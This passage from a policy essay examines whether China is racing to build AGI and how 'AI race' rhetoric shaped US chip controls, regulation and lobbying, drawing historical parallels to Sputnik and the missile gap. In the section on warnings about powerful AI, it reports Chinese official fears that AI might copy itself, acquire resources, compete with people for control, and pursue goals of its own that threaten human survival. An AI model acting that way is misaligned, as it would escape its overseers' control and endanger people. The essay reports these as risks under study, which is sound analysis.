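How China divides the chips it does have is more revealing. The Skeptic complains that they are spread across many small, underused data centers. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, only about 1 percent of the 1.8 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk later estimated were in China. If Beijing were running a Manhattan Project for AGI, the lab most openly devoted to AGI would probably have a larger share, unless the state preferred another lab or a secret one.

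Two other facts suggest that Beijing feels no great urgency. When Washington agreed to sell Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. That makes sense if Beijing wants an independent chip industry in ten years, but not if it thinks a lead of a few months in AI could decide who rules the world. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese labs also still trained their best models largely on Nvidia's newest chips in other countries. If Beijing considered this work vital to its survival, it would be unlikely to leave it in rented data centers that Washington could close to Chinese customers, as Washington began to do in November.

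The best evidence that China is trying to build AGI first is the state's investment in DeepSeek. The national AI industry fund was one of the investors when DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in June 2026. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had just told investors that he was only interested in AGI. But the largest investor was Liang himself, who contributed about 20 billion yuan, and private companies such as Tencent and JD.com also took part.

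People also read a lot into Liang's meetings with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and Xi Jinping soon afterward. The Skeptic notes that the best seats at the meeting with Xi went to hardware makers such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD. The annual work report that Li was preparing when he met Liang promoted AI Plus, phones and computers but didn't mention AGI. A meeting with the premier doesn't guarantee support either. Jack Ma of Alibaba had one in 2013, and regulators later cracked down on his company.

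In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo that China should mobilize to achieve "self-reliance and self-strengthening" in AI, according to MERICS's *China aims for self-reliance in AI, with Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi*. This was a stronger call than any the Skeptic had to answer a few months earlier. But its stated purpose was to free China from foreign suppliers, which a country might want whether or not it believed in AGI.

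### Warnings about powerful AI

Chinese officials also talk about the dangers of competing too hard. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who leads the party's science and technology commission, said China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismisses this as diplomacy. It could be, since a government racing to build AGI first would have good reason to say the same thing.

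Documents written for Chinese readers are harder to dismiss. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a September 2024 safety framework overseen by China's internet regulator. The framework could not rule out that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added that AI's intelligence might make a sudden and unexpected "leap". Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

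In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with its own goals and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't call for slowing AI development, and it may represent only the journal's view. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" to mean a milder "intelligence burst".

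These warnings are evidence that some people close to power take very capable AI seriously. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that nobody would worry about AGI destroying humanity without believing that AGI was possible. The *Qiushi* essay is therefore some evidence that Beijing both believes in AGI and is wary of it. Wariness doesn't rule out trying to build AGI first, since American lab leaders warn about the technology while racing to build it.

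Most officials appear to have more ordinary worries. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI risks in September that did not mention human extinction. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, observes that he put threats to social stability, such as deepfakes and foreign influence operations, first and cyberattacks second.

### Where the two sides disagree

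Hannas and his coauthors think China is racing to build AGI, while Sheehan, Kyle Chan and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University think it is trying to spread AI through its economy. The two groups agree on most of the facts but disagree about what Chinese leaders believe, how much being first matters, and whether adoption is an alternative to AGI or a way of reaching it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and his coauthor Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon. They thought the advisers saw current methods as a promising step but probably not enough. The Believer's counterexample is Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed Xi on AI and is one of the most frequent authors in CSET's collection of papers. Gao wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and called the technology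 a commanding height in the competition between great powers. His article shows that the idea has reached people Xi listens to, though it doesn't establish what Xi himself thinks.

Being first matters enormously if Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, but Sheehan doubts that he is. He told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that specialists in nuclear security find it hard to accept that AI would suddenly make a rival's weapons useless. Chinese leaders who share his doubts have little reason to pay for a race. They could let American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars finding out what works, then copy it within a few months, as Chinese labs have done with reasoning models. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics thinks Chinese companies are more serious about AGI than most experts believe, but even he told Thompson that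 they see themselves as fast followers.

Chan argues in the Brookings commentary that Chinese companies are competing to make AI efficient, widely used and part of physical products, rather than to reach AGI first. He treats Liang and Wu as exceptions. His description of the industry is accurate, but some of it, such as the work on efficiency, would also fit a country racing to AGI with too few chips.

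Physical products are also ambiguous evidence. Qian argues that many Chinese scientists expect AGI to develop gradually through robots and contact with the physical world, while Americans tend to expect a rapid explosion in software. On this view, AI Plus might be a route to AGI, and an analyst who only counted data centers would miss it. Hannas and his coauthors make the same argument about Wuhan. But by this reasoning, every factory camera would count as evidence of a race. The argument is useful only if there are documents in which officials justify AI Plus as a way to reach AGI, and they usually cite growth and productivity instead.

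Each camp recommends a policy that is easier to argue for if its view of whether China is racing is right. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, who think it isn't, want Washington to cooperate with China on safety. CSET's researchers recommend a national program to monitor foreign science.

The adoption camp describes government policy more accurately. Its claim that China as a whole is not racing is weaker, because companies can pursue AGI without orders from the state. American labs did so for years before any commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. If DeepSeek reached AGI first, Washington would have reason to worry even if Xi had not asked for it. A government program would still be more alarming, because Beijing could give it chips and electricity that no private company could get.

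### Secrecy and changes of mind

Beijing could be hiding an AGI program. Estimates of the number of smuggled chips differ by more than a million, which is more than enough to equip an undeclared data center. A small team with a new method would be even harder to find.

But secret programs usually leave traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Americans had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission and guessed that they were working on an atomic bomb. Chinese labs still publish their methods and their best models, and lab leaders told Asia Society's researchers that the government had not pressed them to stop. A program big enough to overtake the American labs would also need buildings and power lines that satellites can photograph.

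The lack of evidence should therefore lower anyone's estimate of the chance that China has a secret crash program, but not to zero. Suppose someone initially puts that chance at 30 percent and thinks such a program would have a 40 percent chance of leaving no public trace. If there were no program, the chance of finding no trace might be 95 percent. Finding none should then cut the estimate from 30 percent to about 15. These inputs are guesses, but the lack of evidence would make no difference only to someone who thought such a program would be almost perfectly hidden.

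A later decision by China to race for AGI is more plausible than a long-running secret effort to build it first. Much of the case that China is not racing dates from early 2025, and ChinaTalk warned at the time that its conclusion might not last. The signs to watch for, it said, were a change in how leaders talk and a radical centralization of resources.

Beijing has since changed how it talks about AI, calling for national mobilization, adding a line about exploring AGI to the five-year plan and publishing the *Qiushi* essay. Investor interest has also grown. In early 2025, no major Chinese startup except perhaps DeepSeek was worth more than $3.3 billion, and by July 2026 DeepSeek was raising money at a valuation of about $71 billion. Thompson interviewed a dozen experts that September and found them less certain than before that China wasn't pursuing AGI.

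Resources have not followed to the same extent. The national fund's stake in DeepSeek is a step in that direction, but chips remain scattered among many companies and local governments. As of late 2026, public evidence indicates that several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI and that the government helps pay for research on it, but it doesn't support Helberg's claim, at least if "China" means the Chinese government. Aschenbrenner's prediction could still prove correct, and it looks more plausible than when he made it.

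### What would settle it

How China allocates its chips will be the best indicator of whether it is trying to build AGI first. The US rule of November 2026 will make it harder for Chinese labs to rent computing power abroad, so Beijing may soon have to decide how to divide a limited supply at home. If it takes chips from cloud companies and local governments and gives them to one or two labs for training, that would be strong evidence that it is willing to sacrifice other goals for AGI. If it keeps sending them to factories and hospitals while DeepSeek and Moonshot fall further behind, the adoption camp is probably right.

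Pooling chips could also help rescue a struggling industry, so it would be useful to know what happened to the resulting models. The export limits Beijing has reportedly considered would not reveal much, because they could have other purposes. A model the government trained with pooled chips and then withheld even from Chinese businesses would be much harder to explain as part of a drive for adoption.

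## How the assessments fed race language

Sam Altman of OpenAI warned some American intelligence officials in 2017 that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China. To keep up, he said, his company would need billions in federal money. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which cites The New Yorker.

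Nobody has published evidence of such a project in the nine years since. Altman may have believed in it, but no public assessment supported the claim at the time. Later speakers usually had a real assessment to quote, though their versions often differed from the original report.

### Before DeepSeek

Technology companies did not invent the idea of a contest with China. In the fall of 2016, Senator Ted Cruz opened a hearing by warning that "ceding leadership" in AI to China, Russia and other governments could harm national security, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026). The hearing took place before Beijing published its AI plan and six years before ChatGPT was released.

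Companies soon found the argument useful. Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". His description of the competitors was reasonable, and US intelligence agencies later called Chinese companies world leaders in image recognition. But the senators had summoned him over a privacy failure, and Chinese progress in facial recognition did not justify carelessness with Facebook users' data.

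Defense contractors used China to argue for more military spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. If he meant all spending, the 2025 figures suggest the opposite, since American cloud companies spent at least 3.6 times as much as Chinese ones. He may have meant government spending, but listeners who missed that distinction would have badly misjudged which country was investing more.

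The clearest example of an assessment leading to a policy is the National Security Commission on AI's work and the chip controls that followed. In 2021 the commission asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission and helped to produce its assessment, later joined the White House science office. According to Transformer, he was one of several people who did the key work on the export controls of October 2022.

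The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how the officials' reasons shifted from concern about the misuse of advanced AI in general, in 2021 and 2022, to concern that China might reach AGI first. By January 2025, Axios was reporting that every background conversation with President Biden's senior aides "came back to China". There was still little public evidence that Beijing wanted to reach AGI first. The aides' view of the technology had changed more than the evidence, and some now expected AGI to arrive suddenly and give its owner lasting dominance.

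Opponents of regulation cited competition from China in their campaign against California's SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to contact their legislators and warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In May 2024, while the bill was before the legislature, Eric Schmidt put the American lead at two or three years. Even if he overestimated the lead, the campaign needed to do more than repeat this warning and explain how safety tests could use up the lead.

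Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. The China argument may have added to the pressure for a veto, but it was not the reason he gave.

### One shock, three policies

Marc Andreessen, the firm's cofounder, gave the DeepSeek shock its best-known slogan when he called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". In a 2023 essay against AI safety regulation, he had already written that the greatest risk of AI was China winning global dominance. President Trump used the milder phrase "wake-up call" and also saw cheaper AI as good news.

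Within days, people were citing DeepSeek in support of conflicting policies. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argued that R1 showed a "very competitive" race and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's AI order. *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank, called on the administration to finish Biden's framework for limiting chip exports worldwide. Critics of the chip controls thought DeepSeek had shown that the controls didn't work.

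| Policy | How supporters used DeepSeek | Where things stood before R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Less regulation | R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke Biden's order | Trump had promised to repeal the order |
| Tighter chip controls | Washington should finish the framework and give China fewer chips | Biden had published the framework a week earlier |
| Freer chip sales | The controls had failed, or had taught DeepSeek to be efficient | Nvidia had called the framework "misguided" |

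None of these policies was new. While Trump was still a candidate, Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, reported his promise to repeal Biden's order "on day one". He kept it on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, so R1 can't have been the reason. Three days later, before the markets had reacted to DeepSeek, he ordered officials to change policies that might hold back AI. Wang's full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War" also ran before that reaction, on the day after the inauguration.

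Two people can agree that China is close behind and sincerely disagree about what to do, so the disagreement doesn't show that everyone was looking for an excuse. Someone who thinks Huawei will soon make good chips may want Nvidia to keep its Chinese customers, while someone who thinks Huawei will struggle may want to cut them off. R1 provided almost no evidence about which of them is right about Huawei.

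If a policy position rests on an assessment, it should change when the assessment does. Sacks argued in January 2025 that the race was too close for America to keep Biden's rules. In September 2026 Trump insisted that "We are leading China", and he still opposed calls to slow AI down. If a close race and a comfortable lead are both reasons not to regulate, the argument depends little on the size of the lead. Supporters of chip controls can likewise treat a good Chinese model as proof that China has too many chips and a poor one as proof that the controls are working.

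DeepSeek probably did cause some smaller changes. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed government testers to study leading Chinese models, and the House Select Committee on China investigated DeepSeek. Probably neither would have happened in the same form if V3 and R1 had been mediocre. These responses also followed most directly from the news, since the release of a surprisingly good foreign model is a good reason to test others.

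### Playing the China card

By early 2026, members of Congress were invoking the AI race on a wide range of issues. According to Roll Call, Representative Brett Guthrie, a Republican, cited an "AI arms race" at a meeting on a bill to let the president waive environmental rules for mineral refineries. Representative Andy Barr, also a Republican, said America was "on the precipice of losing" because China was building coal-fired power plants. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, used the race to attack the Trump administration for selling chips to China. Blake Moore, another Republican, worried that "we just keep saying it" and asked what strategies they had.

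Leaders of both parties had talked about AI as a race with China for some time. In his farewell address, five days before R1 came out, Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him alongside a May 2025 hearing at which Cruz said America had to "beat China" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

Lobbyists think the argument works. Andreessen has said that policymakers in Washington favor AI regulation until he brings up China, and then they want American companies to win. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America (not to be confused with David Sacks) told Transformer it is an "open secret" that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

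In Congress, race language seems to be better at getting attention than at passing laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the ban's supporters had argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China. Senator Jim Banks wants to let American companies buy advanced chips before China and other countries under arms embargoes can. "When you’re in a war, you don’t give your enemy your best weapons," he said, according to an article posted by his office (2026). But neither his bill nor a related House bill had become law by June 2026, despite support from both parties. Race language may matter more in the executive branch, where a few officials can change a chip rule without persuading 60 senators.

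### How 2030 became a deadline

The 2030 date in much race language comes from China's 2017 AI plan, which set it for an industrial goal. In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for an AI Action Plan. The submission, as quoted in Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan*, described American companies approaching AGI, "with a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) determined to overtake us by 2030". Putting the date beside AGI made it look like a date for winning the race to AGI. US intelligence agencies repeated the date later that month but didn't tie it to AGI.

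OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and in every policy proposal. It cited beating China as a reason to build data centers faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright restrictions on training data. The copyright argument could justify many other exemptions. Chinese labs might well gain an advantage if American ones had to pay for every book, but the same is true of wages, electricity and taxes, and few people think Congress should exempt AI companies from paying those.

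The White House opened its July 2025 Action Plan by declaring that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan favored faster construction and more government use of AI, as OpenAI had asked, but did not adopt its copyright request. Many other organizations also submitted comments. *AI in every home*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reviewed 755 comments and found that organizations were generally split between those that stressed American leadership and those that wanted more federal guardrails. The administration could choose which to follow, and it had already ordered officials to remove obstacles to AI. OpenAI may have influenced the details, but the administration already wanted much of what it requested.

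By this time officials disagreed about what winning would mean. Some of Biden's aides had thought of AGI as the finish line. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser under Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, which made selling chips abroad part of the race. *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, a paper from the R Street Institute think tank, blames poorly communicated export controls for pushing countries away from American suppliers. Banks thinks selling chips to China arms an enemy.

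### What happens to a number

Stanford's figure of 2.7 percent for the gap between the best American and Chinese models shows how an assessment becomes race language. The figure is a percentage of the Arena's vote-based ratings, and such percentages mean very little. In May 2026, Michael Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute used it as a warning in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), writing that Anthropic's best model led its Chinese rival "by a mere 2.7%". Rosen also wrote that the gap had once been in double digits, when some experts thought China would need more than seven months to catch up, though a gap in votes and a lag in months are different measurements.

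The seven-month figure came from Yusuf Mahmood's testimony to a House hearing that April. Rosen quoted it after the words "it used to be the case that", which presented Mahmood's current estimate as a past gap that China had since overcome. In the same month, government testers put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind.

Rosen used the shrunken gap to argue for enforcing chip controls and against Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to pause the construction of data centers. There is a case for each policy, but the 2.7 percent gap does not strengthen it. At the same hearing, Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a technology policy group, had compared selling China advanced chips to "selling rockets to the Soviets during the space race".

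Assessments also include claims from people with a stake in the issue. The House report on DeepSeek opened with an unnamed AI executive's guess at the US lead, and Luong's paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission included an Andreessen Horowitz partner's rough estimate of how many startups use Chinese models. A lobbyist can now cite a congressional commission as the source of that estimate.

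### From Kimi K3 to November 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3 set off the same process in July 2026. A day after the announcement, Axios declared that America's lead was gone, although K3 was still behind the leading US models.

Opponents of data centers were making the opposite claim. Food & Water Watch's *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026), published five days after K3's announcement, called the race a "myth" that gives technology companies free rein. A campaign against data centers has as much reason to play down Chinese competition as their builders have to exaggerate it. Neither China's lag nor K3 settles whether a town should let a data center use its water.

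In an August essay on the future of AI, Zuckerberg stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". He had told senators something similar in 2018, when the issue was Facebook's handling of personal data. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) records that in September Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

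Trump's tone had softened by early November, when Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. This is more useful than most race language because it sets a checkable condition. A rule that delayed American models by a month would still leave them ahead if China is four to eight months behind. But Trump didn't say how far behind was too far, or who would measure the gap.

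### Studies that count the language

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) is the largest count of race language in AI news, but its data end in 2020, before ChatGPT. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET searched 7.9 million news articles from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then looked for "AI" within 20 characters of words such as "Sputnik", "arms race", "battle" or "rivalry", and compared the results with three other themes: killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush.

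Competition was the most common of the four, with 1,702 uses, and by 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three combined. But it appeared in only 1.3 percent of that year's AI articles, and its share had peaked in 2015. The method probably overcounts by including contests between companies (Google was the organization these articles mentioned most) and undercounts by missing passages about beating China when the key words are too far apart. Three press release services supplied about 30 percent of the uses, so some of what looks like news coverage is companies promoting themselves.

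An earlier study, CSET's *Mainframes*, examined why people used such language. It classified each use in more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs by whether it was meant to explain the world, motivate change or criticize the idea of a race. Most were meant to explain. The Americans who most often used the language to motivate change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department. This supports the suspicion that people who are asking for something favor race language, though these are also the people reporters on AI and defense quote most often.

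In *International AI Narratives Research*, Daniel Stone of Cambridge (2024) compared the language of politicians, officials, companies, advocates, academics and the public in the US, Britain and the European Union, using a coded sample of 300,000 words. Companies described AI as a journey and a race with "striking discipline", while advocates and academics never settled on a metaphor of their own. A race in this sense needn't be against China, so the finding doesn't show how often companies mention China.

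Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted statements into themes, including "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies' AI promotes American values and interests. Leach concluded that industry witnesses laid out this idea and senators then took it up.

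The examples don't establish that senators took up this language after hearing it from companies. At the first hearing, Senator Chris Coons worried about Chinese AI reinforcing the Communist Party's values. The industry statements Leach quotes about China's approach and preserving the US lead came from witnesses at the third and fifth hearings. Cruz had also been warning about China since 2016. Senators may well learn from companies, but showing it would require comparing what the same senators said before and after hearing from them.

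*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and three co-authors, traces how technology companies used the race to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. One of the four wrote the Transformer article, which draws heavily on the paper. Tracing can show who said what and when, which a word count can't. But researchers who look for companies invoking China will find them, so they also need to know how often companies lobby without mentioning it.

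In an earlier chapter, Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That fits most of the evidence on Beijing's aims, but nobody has tested the "almost entirely" by counting comparable Chinese speech. The counts described here all stop before January 2025, so they can't show whether DeepSeek made race language more common or gave people a new example for what they were already saying.

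### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. The launch alarmed Americans partly because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead across the world.

Andreessen's comparison of R1 to Sputnik gets the order wrong. The Soviet Union reached orbit first, and the United States launched its own satellite less than four months later. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released o1, so China was the country catching up, as the United States had been after Sputnik. The comparison works better for the surprise, since many Americans had underestimated their rival in both cases.

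The disputes over Chinese AI more closely resemble the missile gap that followed Sputnik. In August 1958, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the claim that America was falling behind. American spy satellites began returning film in August 1960, and by September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now think there were about four.

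The 1958 estimate described what Soviet factories could build if their government gave missiles priority, but politicians and journalists treated it as a forecast of what the government would do. People make the same mistake of inferring intention from ability when they take the strength of Chinese labs as evidence of a national plan to reach AGI first.

Rendall and colleagues see another similarity to past threat inflation, because much of the lobbying comes from a technology industry that has information others lack and a stake in competitive policies. During the missile gap, the US Air Force gave some of the highest estimates of Soviet missiles while seeking money for its own missiles. Today AI companies hold the best records of Chinese copying and compete with the companies they accuse. This similarity is a good reason to ask for the records, but it doesn't show that the AI companies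 are exaggerating.

Rendall and colleagues also argue that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". This is true of computing power. In 2025, official estimates of how many AI chips Huawei could make in a year ranged from 200,000 to a few million, a spread comparable to that in 1958 estimates of Soviet weapons. A satellite can photograph a data center but can't count the chips inside. The Soviet estimates were far too high, while the errors about Huawei went in both directions, with the 200,000 figure far too low.

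For the models themselves, I would reverse the comparison.

Anyone with enough chips could download R1 and test it on the day it came out, while nobody in Washington could inspect a Soviet missile in 1958. The public waited about four years after Sputnik for a reliable count of Soviet missiles. Government testers published scores for DeepSeek's models within eight months of the shock, and by 2026 they were testing some Chinese models within about a week of release.

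Better evidence has not settled the argument about AI the way a new count largely settled the one about missiles in 1961. One reason may be that a missile count stays roughly right for months, while a new model can make a test score out of date in weeks. Another is that much race language, such as the claim that America must win, doesn't depend on how far behind China is.

### Rivalry without a finish line

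Many people who use race language would say they are only describing what they see. Chhabra (2025), who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, told senators that the Chinese Communist Party seeks "run-the-table dominance" of the most critical technologies and wants other countries to depend on China. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Even Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer who calls the race framing "incomplete", told Roll Call that "the competition itself is real".

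The rivalry between the United States and China is real. Washington restricts China's access to chips, Beijing wants to replace American suppliers, and companies in each country try to release better models than the other's. Calling this a race isn't necessarily an exaggeration, and critics who call the whole contest a myth overstate their case.

But a race also has a finish line and a winner. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* objects to this part of the Action Plan and compares it to how Washington treated the space race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the contest with China isn't a race and isn't worth running. They have a point about the finish line in most of the competition that anyone can measure. A company can lead in coding one month and fall behind the next, and the country that sells the most AI this year still has to compete for sales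 next year.

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the first country to build superintelligence to gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. If he is right, the AI race has a finish line. But his prediction is about what the technology will do, so measuring China's lag cannot confirm it. An official who says that China is six months behind and that America must therefore win is assuming this prediction without defending it.

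Khawam advises judging each policy on its own merits, because people use the race to "unlock" everything from faster construction to limits on state laws. A supporter of chip controls can do that by estimating how many chips a rule would keep from Chinese labs and how long it would delay their next models. Someone who wants to waive environmental rules at a refinery needs different estimates, such as how much of a mineral American chipmakers lack and how soon the refinery could supply it.
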